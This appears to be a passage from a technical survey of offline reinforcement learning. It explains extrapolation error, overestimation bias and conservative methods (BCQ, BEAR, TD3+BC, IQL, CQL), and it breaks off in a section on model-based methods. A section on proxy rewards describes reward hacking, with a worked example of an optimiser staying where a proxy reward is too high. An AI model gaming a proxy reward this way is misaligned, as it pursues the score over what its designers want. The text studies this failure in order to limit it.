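# Using pessimism from offline reinforcement learning to limit how far a reward is trusted

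## Why estimates fail outside the data, for values and for rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes a series of decisions, learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The agent usually learns online, by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. In offline reinforcement learning, it cannot try anything and must learn to act well from a fixed set of records of someone or something else acting. This suits settings where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, where histories of real patients exist but no clinic would let a partly trained program prescribe.

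Offline agents often fail by overestimating the value of actions missing from their data, then choosing those actions because of the estimates. Much of the field's work has gone into preventing this. Reward functions, whether written by hand or learned, can have a problem that looks similar. A reward can be reliable in familiar situations but not elsewhere, and an agent that maximises it may well end up in unfamiliar situations. Whether methods that address the first problem also work on the second depends on how alike the two are, and comparing them requires some vocabulary.

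### States, actions and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, which describes its situation fully enough that earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. The agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, perhaps with some randomness, and gives a reward $r$. For a simulated one-legged robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, the action a set of torques, and the reward its current forward speed. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state.

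The agent maximises total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking that action and then following a given policy. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy would have no need to plan. It could compare the available actions and take the one with the highest number. The Bellman equation makes these values learnable by splitting them into the reward now and the value of what follows:

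$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Q-learning turns the equation into a procedure. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and, after each transition, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. This update is called a Bellman backup. Using the agent's own estimate for the next state in the target is called bootstrapping. The estimates converge to the correct values if a table holds a separate entry for every state and action and the agent keeps visiting every entry. Each full round of exact backups shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

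Problems of practical interest usually have too many states to store a value for every state and action in a table. A robot with continuous joint angles, for example, almost never meets the same state twice. Practitioners therefore fit a function, now usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and returns an estimate. The network estimates values for pairs the agent has never tried by generalising from those it has tried.

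### A fixed dataset and what it covers

An offline dataset is a collection of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced them, such as that of a hospital's doctors, a human operator or an earlier version of the agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares the learner to an econometrician with observational data, who has a log but cannot change the decisions it records.

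To do better than the behaviour policy, the learner has to act differently from it, so it has to answer what Levine and colleagues describe as "what if" questions, about courses of action that the data do not show. These questions enter the backup through the action $a'$ inside the maximum. The state, the action, the reward and the next state all come from the record, but the maximum runs over everything the agent could do at $s'$, including actions nobody took there. For those actions, the estimate is whatever number the network returns.

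The support of a distribution is the set of states and actions to which it gives more than zero probability. An action outside the support of the behaviour policy will never turn up in the data, however large the dataset grows. But support is all or nothing, and an action that appears once in a million transitions is hardly better known than one that never appears. Coverage is the graded notion: how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Measuring it requires the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each pair of state and action:

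$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, divide the share of time a policy would spend on each pair by that pair's share of the data, and use the largest ratio as a measure of coverage. If a policy would spend 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is at least 100. If the policy ever leaves the support of the data, the ratio is infinite. For one standard method of estimating a policy's value, their error bound grows with the square root of the ratio and shrinks with the square root of the number of transitions, so a ratio of 100 requires a hundred times as much data as a ratio of 1 to reach the same bound. Coverage depends on the policy, so a million transitions of expert driving cover an expert's policy very well but include almost nothing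 about a beginner's swerves.

Small departures from the data can also grow. Levine and colleagues consider a learner that only has to copy the best action, which is given for every state in the dataset. If it errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of states like those in the data, the best possible guarantee on its total number of mistakes over an episode of $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can also get the best action for states it reaches by itself, the guarantee grows as $H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, these bounds are on the order of 100 mistakes and one mistake, respectively. The first bound is larger because a single mistake can carry the copying learner into a state unlike anything in its data, where the 1% error rate no longer applies, and it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode.

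### How a maximum selects overestimates

*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) explains how taking a maximum over estimates can cause overestimation even when their errors average to zero. Suppose each estimate is the true value plus a random error with mean zero. Among actions of about equal worth, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the highest error. The error of the chosen action is therefore positive on average.

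Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. The figure is 0.56 for two actions and 2.51 for a hundred, because more actions give more chances of a large positive error. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) simulated this set-up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* and also found that the bias rose with the number of actions. They proved a lower bound on the bias that doesn't require the errors to be independent or normal. If $m$ actions are equally good, the errors sum to exactly zero across them and the mean squared error is $C$, then the maximum is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C = 1$, that is one third. The bound holds whether the errors come from noise, scarce data or a poorly fitting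 network.

Bootstrapping then passes the bias from state to state. Suppose every reward is 0, so every true value is also 0, but each state has ten such actions and every backup adds a fresh bias of 1.54. The estimated value of a state is then too high by 1.54 plus 0.99 times the excess at the next state. Repeated over all later states, this gives a total excess of $1.54/(1-0.99) = 154$. After 100 rounds of backups, the excess would already be about 98.

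This is close to a worst case because it has ties everywhere. Thrun and Schwartz noted that the bias vanishes where the gap between the best action and the second best is too large for the errors to close. They expected a large bias in fine-grained navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and a smaller one in board games, where few are. The multiplier of 100 applies more generally. Jiang and Xie restate a classical bound under which the values can be wrong by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ if the estimates violate the Bellman equation by at most $\delta$ anywhere.

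Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimating values does harm when the excess is uneven. Adding the same amount to every value leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but an uneven excess can produce a false ranking, which backups then spread from one state to all the states that lead to it. The researchers checked this on Atari video games with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network. In the six games they plotted, DQN's estimates ended up consistently higher than what its policy earned, and in two games with extreme overestimates, scores dropped just as the overestimation began.

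Those agents were at least learning online. An online agent that overrates an action will soon try it and lower its estimate when the result is disappointing. An offline agent can't try the action, so it never gets this correction.

### Failing on data that another agent learned from

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed how much this matters. They used the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic value estimates of states and actions missing from the data. The term is also useful for the error of any learned or designed function on inputs unlike those it was fitted to or checked on.

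The main test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. The learner was DDPG, an off-policy algorithm, which means it can in principle learn from data another policy produced. DDPG trains a critic network to estimate Q-values and an actor network to output the action with the highest estimated Q-value. With continuous actions, the actor replaces an explicit maximum over actions. The discount factor was 0.99. The experimenters ran five random seeds and tested the agents every 5,000 steps, averaging over ten episodes.

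They tested the offline learner in three settings, each with a million steps of data. In the first, the data was the complete training record of another DDPG agent, with heavy random noise added to its actions to make the data varied. In the second, the data came from a trained expert. In the third, two DDPG agents trained at the same time on the same growing record, which came from only one of them acting with mild noise.

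The offline learner did worse than the agent that had produced the data in all three experiments. On the expert's data, it soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. On the wide-ranging data, its estimates were unstable and its performance suffered. The side-by-side version is the most informative because it rules out bad data as the explanation. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions, which were good enough for the acting agent to learn from, yet the offline learner did much worse in every trial. The comparison even favoured the offline learner in one respect, since its tests ran without exploration noise while the average return of the recorded episodes included it.

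A toy case from the same paper shows the mechanism in a simple form. There are two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for taking action $a_1$ in state $s_0$. The dataset holds just the two transitions of the best policy, $a_1$ in $s_0$ and then $a_0$ in $s_1$. A kernel-based learner, which values an action by averaging over recorded examples of it, has one example of each. At a discount of 0.99 it correctly values $a_1$ in $s_0$ at about 50.3 and $a_0$ in $s_1$ at about 49.7. But it also applies each value to the other state, so it picks $a_1$ in both. The resulting policy is wrong in $s_1$, even though all the data were optimal and the learner's estimates on those data were right.

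Fujimoto and colleagues, whose findings led them to the early offline algorithm BCQ, also reported that DDPG learned well on two very small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. The data came from only 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour, but random actions cover a space that small. Learning without interaction can therefore work when the data has good coverage, which it seldom does in larger problems. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same shortfall on several Atari games, where existing algorithms trained on data from a single behaviour policy did worse than both that policy and an online DQN.

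*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), the most thorough follow-up, suggests that overestimation is only part of the explanation. It repeated the side-by-side experiment on 57 Atari games. The passive agent generally failed here too, and after 100 million steps the two agents ranked different actions as best in more than 75% of states on average. Yet strong and growing overestimates appeared in only about 12 games. Training the passive agent on the active agent's own bootstrapping targets removed the overestimation relative to the active agent, but on a set of four games the passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest.

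Ostrovski and colleagues also started the passive agent as an exact copy of a trained one and had it learn from data that the frozen original kept producing. Its performance decayed rapidly. It also collapsed when they dropped bootstrapping and fitted the network to observed returns by ordinary regression. The network was accurate on actions that were common in the data and wrong on rare ones, and a few such errors are enough to mislead a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate. Letting the passive agent generate 10% to 20% of the data itself helped substantially, and an even split closed the gap with the active agent. They conclude that thin data coverage combined with a network that generalises too freely causes the failure, and that bootstrapping amplifies it.

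### The same failure in a reward

That conclusion makes the comparison with rewards plausible, since a reward function involves no bootstrapping. The discussion above treated the reward as given and correct. As Levine and colleagues summarise it, the reward function defines what an agent should do and the learning algorithm determines how. But designers can rarely write down exactly what they want. The agent has no direct access to the true reward, which would capture what they want, so it optimises a proxy reward. The proxy may be a designed reward, which someone wrote by hand, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements, usually comparisons between outputs.

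A proxy reward, whether designed by hand or learned from human ratings, is checked in a limited set of situations. The designer of a hopping robot's reward watches some robots hop and confirms that better hopping scores higher. Human raters compare answers from today's language model. The agent is then optimised over every situation it can reach, and a strong optimiser will find those where the proxy reward is too high, for the same reason that choosing the highest of ten noisy estimates tends to select an overestimate.

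The resemblance holds in the algebra too. Write $e(s,a)$ for the proxy reward minus the true reward. A policy's total discounted reward is its average reward under its own occupancy measure, times $1/(1-\gamma)$. Its proxy score therefore exceeds its true score by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[e(s,a)\big]$$

Jiang and Xie prove a formula of this form for value estimates, with $e$ replaced by the amount by which the estimates violate the Bellman equation. In both cases, the error matters where the optimised policy goes. A small error on the data, or in the designer's tests, helps only to the extent that the policy stays within the situations they cover.

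Suppose a proxy is exactly right in 99% of the situations a designer would sample and 10 points too high in the other 1%. Its average error in a check is 0.1 per step, which looks fine. Suppose honest behaviour earns 1 per step under both the proxy and the true reward, while behaviour in the faulty 1% earns a true reward of −5 and a proxy reward of 5. At a discount of 0.99, an optimiser that can stay in the faulty region will get a total proxy reward of 500 and a total true reward of −500. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. Underestimates draw much less attention, because a policy avoids whatever the proxy underrates, and the loss is a missed opportunity.

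Value errors and reward errors have different causes and possible corrections, but in both cases the agent maximises a function over a wider range of situations than the function was fitted to or checked on. Offline reinforcement learning has methods for keeping a policy away from actions whose estimated values the data cannot support. The open question is whether those methods can also keep an agent in states where a proxy reward is a good guide to the true one, and how much capability the agent would lose by staying there.

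## Avoiding actions the data does not contain

An offline learner goes wrong when the Bellman backup takes a maximum over actions that are not in the data. One family of methods limits which actions the policy may choose, so that the backup doesn't rely on estimates for the others. Another lowers the value estimates for unfamiliar actions until the maximum no longer selects them. Both are model-free, which means they learn values from recorded transitions without modeling how the environment responds.

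### Choosing among actions like the recorded ones

With a table of values, restricting the actions takes one small change to Q-learning. The target for a transition becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. In the two-state example of the previous section, each state has one recorded action, so the maximum has only one candidate and the learner acts correctly in both states. Fujimoto and colleagues proved a more general result for environments without randomness. If the data consists of whole episodes, the restricted procedure finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. It can do strictly better by joining parts of different episodes. If one driver took a fast road to a junction and a slow road out of it, and another driver did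 the reverse, the learner can take both fast roads.

Continuous actions almost never repeat exactly, so the table version can't be used directly. BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) replaces the list of recorded actions with a generative model, a network that learns to produce actions resembling the recorded ones for a given state. To act, BCQ draws $n$ proposals from this model. Another network adjusts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ to raise its Q-value, and BCQ takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ reduces to behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, when $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, and to ordinary Q-learning when $n$ is very large and $\Phi$ spans the whole range of actions.

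BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates. The estimates tend to differ most for states that are rare in the data, so this steers the policy away from actions that lead to those states.

Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on the three kinds of data where DDPG had failed, and on a fourth with 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in every case, and it beat the noisy expert by a wide margin. The only method that did better than BCQ was behavioural cloning on clean expert data.

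### Matching support instead of frequencies

A generative model proposes actions about as often as they occur in the data. If an action makes up 1% of the records in a state, a set of ten proposals will include it less than 10% of the time, however good it is. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argued in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that a policy should be restricted to the support of the behaviour policy but not to its action frequencies, because the danger comes from actions outside the data.

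Suppose in some state the behaviour policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. A is worth 0, B is worth 10, and there is enough data on both to know this. A policy that has to match these frequencies earns 1 on average, the same as the behaviour policy, while a policy that only has to stay within the support can take B every time and earn 10.

A looser limit on frequencies gives a result in between. One common measure of how far the new policy departs from the behaviour policy is the KL divergence, here the average, over the new policy's choices, of the logarithm of the new policy's probability divided by the behaviour policy's. Always taking B has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$. If the limit is 0.1, the new policy can raise B's share only to about 26% and earns about 2.6. The limit rules out most of the available improvement, even though the estimate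 for B was sound.

The argument for support depends on that estimate being sound, and it rarely is for actions that barely appear in the data. Kumar and colleagues therefore set a threshold $\epsilon$ and exclude every action whose probability under the behaviour policy is below it. Their error bound has two parts: one grows as the permitted policies stray further from the data, and the other is the loss from excluding the best policy. Raising $\epsilon$ reduces the first part and increases the second.

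An experiment in a small grid world illustrated the trade-off. The goal was in one corner, and the behaviour policy mostly walked to another. Without a constraint, large errors spread from rarely visited squares into well-visited ones. Learning only the value of the behaviour policy kept errors small but gave a poor route. A support constraint kept most of the error out and still allowed a good route.

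The BEAR algorithm can't apply the threshold directly because the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown. Instead, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples by how similar their members are within and between the sets. With only four or five samples in each set, MMD detects actions that fall far from the recorded ones but is not very sensitive to exact frequencies. In simulations, it behaved roughly like a comparison of supports. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this justification is mostly empirical, and found BEAR numerically unstable on some datasets with a narrow range of behaviour.

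Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on simulated robots with data from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. With a million transitions from a partly trained policy, BEAR beat BCQ and an unconstrained learner by large margins, while BCQ often scored about the same as behavioural cloning. On random data, the unconstrained learner often did well and BCQ did poorly. This fits the argument, since a random policy tries a wide range of actions and so leaves few outside the data. Replacing MMD with a KL constraint worked well on optimal data but gave worse results on medium-quality data, where there was more to gain from changing how often each action was taken.

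### Pulling the policy towards the recorded actions

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of this machinery was necessary. They started from TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, and added a single term to the policy's objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\Big]$$

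TD3+BC trains its policy to maximise an objective with two parts. The first part rewards actions with high Q-values, and the second penalises the squared distance from the recorded action. The weight $\lambda$ on the first part is 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value, so multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the balance between the two parts. The only other change to TD3 is to rescale the features of each state. TD3+BC matched the best offline algorithms of its time on a standard benchmark in less than half their running time. Such methods are called behaviour-regularised because they penalise distance from the behaviour policy instead of forbidding it.

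In any single state, the penalty is the average squared distance to the recorded actions, which equals the squared distance to their *mean* plus a constant. If the Q-value rises with slope $q$ as the action increases, the best choice is the mean plus $\lambda q/2$, so the policy moves away from the mean in proportion to the slope. This works well when the recorded actions cluster around one point. But if half the drivers swerved left around an obstacle and half swerved right, the penalty is smallest for driving straight into it, which nobody did, and only the Q-values can push the policy to one side.

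Performance then depends on the weight. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) says the constraint must be strict enough to stop overestimates from spreading but loose enough to allow improvement on the data. There may be no weight that does both. *ManiSkill* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, tested several weights in one drawer-opening environment with 300 demonstrations. TD3+BC did worse than plain behavioural cloning at every non-zero weight on the Q-values, even at a hundredth of the original weight.

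### Learning values without querying unseen actions

In all of these methods, the critic still evaluates actions that a network proposes, and some may be unlike anything in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which evaluates the critic only on recorded state-action pairs. The difficulty is estimating the value of the best recorded action without searching for it.

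IQL trains a second network, $V(s)$, to estimate a high-end average of the Q-values of the recorded actions in a state. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore weights squared errors by $\tau$ when $V$ is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high. The value of $V$ that minimizes this loss is called an expectile. It is the ordinary average at $\tau = 0.5$ and approaches the maximum over the recorded actions as $\tau$ approaches 1.

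In the example with A worth 0 and B worth 10, the expectile is 1 at $\tau = 0.5$, 5 at $\tau = 0.9$ and about 9.2 at $\tau = 0.99$. With a high $\tau$, the learner's estimate gets close to the value of B even though 90% of the records show A.

IQL then trains the Q-network on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ with ordinary squared error, which averages over the different states an action may lead to. Keeping this step separate from the expectile step matters when the environment is random. The expectile favours good actions, but if IQL applied it directly to the targets, it would also favour transitions that were merely lucky.

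This gives values but no policy. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes one way to get a policy, by copying the recorded actions with weights $\exp\big(k\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)$. At $k = 0$, this is behavioural cloning. At $k = 0.5$, B's share in the example rises from 10% to 94%. An unrecorded action gets no weight because there is nothing to copy.

IQL doesn't remove all overestimation. With $\tau$ near 1, $V$ depends on the highest estimates among the recorded actions, and some of those will be high because of noise in a few records. The policy can still produce an unrecorded action, because it is a network and generalises from one state to another.

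### Lowering the values instead

Restricting the policy does not correct the errors in the Q-function. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared BEAR's Q-values for the recorded actions in expert Hopper data with the highest Q-value among a sample of random actions. The highest random-action value was larger throughout training, the gap grew, and the policy eventually got worse.

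Their alternative, conservative Q-learning (CQL), changes the loss of the Q-function:

$$\min_Q \;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the usual Bellman target and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions, usually the current policy or something close to it. The first term pushes down the values of actions that are likely under $\mu$, and the second pushes up the values of actions in the data. The two cancel for an action that is equally likely under $\mu$ and in the data. The squared error keeps the values near their Bellman targets, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the first two terms relative to it.

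With a table, each entry can take any value, so the minimum comes from setting the derivative for each entry to zero. Write $\pi_\beta$ for the behaviour policy, and suppose for now that it takes every action at least occasionally. For action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is

$$\alpha\big(\mu(a|s) - \pi_\beta(a|s)\big) + \pi_\beta(a|s)\big(Q(s,a) - y(s,a)\big) = 0$$

and solving it gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

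In CQL, each backup subtracts a penalty that depends on how much more often the policy takes an action than that action appears in the data. When the policy takes an action less often than it appears in the data, the penalty is negative and raises the action's value. CQL therefore does not guarantee that each individual Q-value is below its true value.

The guarantee is about the policy's average. Let $\mu$ be the policy $\pi$ itself and average the penalty over the policy's own choices:

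$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

The right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If the Bellman targets are exact, any positive $\alpha$ therefore makes the estimated value of the policy a lower bound on its true value. The penalties add up over time, discounted as rewards are. At $\alpha = 1$ and a discount of 0.99, a policy with a divergence of 9 in every state gets an estimate 900 below its true value.

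Real targets come from a finite number of records and may be too high. The lower bound then holds with high probability if, in every state in the data,

$$\alpha\,\chi^2(\pi,\pi_\beta)(s) > \frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of records from state $s$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $C$ depends on how noisy the environment is and how much confidence the designer wants. The penalty, in other words, has to be larger than the sampling error it guards against. Kumar and colleagues prove versions of the bound for tables, for linear functions and for some neural networks, but not for deep networks in general.

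The closed form also shows that CQL is close to restricting the policy. In the tabular case, CQL finds the policy with the highest return in the recorded data minus $\alpha$ times its accumulated chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy. This heavily penalises changes in how often actions are taken. Always taking an action that the behaviour policy takes 10% of the time gives a KL divergence of 2.3 and a chi-squared divergence of 9. For an action it takes 0.1% of the time, the figures are 6.9 and 999. The case for support matching therefore counts against CQL as well. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL's scores fell as the random share grew.

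### A common action and a rare one

Suppose an agent makes a single decision. Action A makes up 90% of the records, and its recorded average matches its true value of 5. Action B makes up the other 10%, and its few records average 8. Without a penalty, the agent would always take B. The table gives CQL's estimates for four policies at $\alpha = 1$. It also gives what each policy really earns in two cases, one where B is worth 8, as recorded, and one where the records were lucky and B is worth only 4.

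| Policy | Average in the records | Penalty | CQL estimate | True value if B is worth 8 | True value if B is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Behaviour policy (10% B) | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 23.5% B | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Always B | 8.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

CQL would choose to take B 23.5% of the time, because that policy has the highest estimate. If B is worth 8, the agent has given up most of the available gain. If B is worth 4, the agent has still moved towards the worse action, and the policy's estimated value of 5.5 is above its true value of 4.8. The penalty of 0.2 was too small to cover an error of about 0.9, so the condition for the lower bound fails.

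A weight of about 4.7 would restore the bound for that particular policy. But a larger weight also moves CQL's chosen policy closer to the behaviour policy, where the penalty shrinks towards zero. The behaviour policy itself has no penalty at any weight, so its estimate is still 0.4 too high if B's records were lucky. At weights of 0.15 or less, CQL's chosen policy always takes B.

The dataset is the same in both cases, so the averages in it can't determine the right weight. Choosing the weight requires knowing how misleading the records could be, which the constant $C$ represents. In practice, Kumar and colleagues chose the setting by hand. On Atari games, they used a weight of 4 when training on 1% of the available data and 1 when training on 10%, consistent with the theory that more data calls for a smaller penalty. On the simulated robots, the algorithm adjusted $\alpha$ during training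 to keep the gap between the pushed-down and pushed-up values near a target, but they also had to choose the target, which differed between groups of tasks. Tuning such a weight without trying the policy out is a large part of the practical difficulty of confinement.

The example assumes that both actions appear in the data. If the values are stored in a table, the value of an unrecorded action would fall without limit, because no squared-error term counteracts the penalty. With a network, the fall depends on how the network generalises. The common version of CQL replaces the push-down term with $\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth version of the maximum. This term pushes down most on the action with the highest current value, so the penalty acts mainly where an overestimate would do damage.

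Measurements on three Hopper datasets supported the lower bound. CQL's estimates were between 7 and 43 points below the returns its policies earned. As the theory predicts, a variant without the push-up term was more pessimistic, with estimates between 23 and 157 points too low. BEAR's estimates were too high on all three datasets, by 4 to about 1,400 points. Taking the lowest estimate from twenty Q-networks still gave values thousands of points too high.

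### Benchmark results in 2020 and since

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table shows some of their results. BRAC-v penalises divergence from the behaviour policy.

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | BEAR | BRAC-v | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, partly trained policy | 6.6 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
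| Two-legged walker, random and expert data | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Hopper, partly trained and expert data | 111.9 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 111.0 |
| Ant robot in a medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 26.5 | −2.5 | 39.2 |

CQL performed about as well as the best earlier methods on data from a single policy. Its large gains came from mixed data, where the learner has to separate good behaviour from bad, and from mazes, where it has to join pieces of different routes. Behavioural cloning matched or beat CQL on a few datasets.

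These scores are historical and don't give a reliable ranking today. When Fujimoto and Gu removed CQL's smaller implementation changes, such as a different network architecture and an initial phase of pure imitation, its performance dropped sharply on many tasks. Part of CQL's advantage therefore came from details that aren't part of its theory. Rawat (2026) likewise finds that small implementation choices can determine whether a reinforcement learning algorithm converges.

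More recent work supports the continued use of these methods. *Expert or not?* (2025) credits TD3+BC with strong performance on a variety of tasks despite its simplicity, and *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* presents IQL as a way to estimate the value of the best policy. Neither assessment ranks the methods for 2025 or 2026, and the older results suggest that any ranking would depend on the data. Clean demonstrations favour copying, while mixed data favours methods that can change the frequencies or join episodes together.

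### Familiar actions can lead to unfamiliar states

All of these methods compare the policy with the data one state at a time. A policy that always takes B stays within the support at every step. But if the earlier behaviour policy, which takes B 10% of the time, chooses independently at each of ten steps, it takes B all ten times in only one in ten billion episodes. If ten Bs lead to a state that no other sequence reaches, the new policy will end up in a state with no records.

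In a state the dataset doesn't contain, there are no recorded actions to restrict the policy to. BCQ's generative model will still propose actions, but it can only extrapolate from other states. CQL's penalty uses only states from the dataset, so it doesn't push down any values in the missing ones. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in the CQL paper that although training doesn't query the Q-function in unfamiliar states, the policy may still reach them when it runs.

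The theory behind BEAR shows the same weakness. Its bound on how far the permitted policies can stray from the data includes the factor

$$1 + \frac{\gamma\,(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\epsilon)}$$

where $f(\epsilon)$ is the share of the data that comes from the rarest state those policies can reach. With a discount of 0.99, a threshold of 10% and a rarest state that makes up 0.01% of the data, the factor is about 891,000. The bound is finite but says almost nothing. In the BEAR paper, Kumar and colleagues name direct constraints on the distribution of states as future work, partly because restricting actions can also be too strict when the data mixes several policies.

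Fujimoto and Gu found signs of the problem in trained policies. When they ran a trained offline policy for ten episodes, the worst episode was often far below the average, while policies trained online performed consistently. This held for every offline algorithm they tested, including TD3+BC, whose policy is deterministic. They suggest this happens because the policies generalise poorly to states missing from the data, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

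Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct it. They added small random disturbances to recorded states and trained the policy to move from the disturbed states to the next states in the data. On one dataset of partly trained Hopper behaviour, their method scored 95.2, against 58.0 for CQL. Their CQL figures are identical to those from 2020, so some of the gap may come from other differences in training. The method also covers only states a small disturbance away from the data, whereas the policy in the example above had gone ten steps beyond it. COMBO, an extension of CQL, goes further and also lowers values in states that a learned model of the environment generates.

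The gap also matters for proxy rewards, because a series of actions that are each ordinary can lead a policy to states where the proxy is wrong.

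## Penalising what a learned model is unsure of

Model-based offline learning fits a model of the environment to the dataset and trains the policy on transitions that the model generates. These transitions can include states that are not in the dataset, which gives the learner some information about those states, but the model's predictions for them may be wrong.

### Training on generated experience

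The model takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next state, written $\hat T(s'|s,a)$. It can be trained by supervised learning because every recorded transition includes the next state. MBPO, which several offline methods build on, starts from a recorded state, lets the current policy choose an action, and samples the next state from the model. It continues from the sampled state in the same way for a few steps. A model-free learner called SAC then trains on the generated and recorded transitions together.

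Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *MOPO* that MBPO did far better than SAC alone on fixed datasets, even though MBPO has no safeguards for them. On data recorded while training HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, MBPO scored 47.3 on the D4RL scale and SAC scored −2.4.

The trouble comes from optimising against the model's errors. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the true value of a state under policy $\pi$, and $T$ for the real environment. The error that matters is the difference between the value of the predicted next state and that of the real one:

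$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

A policy's return in the model exceeds its real return by

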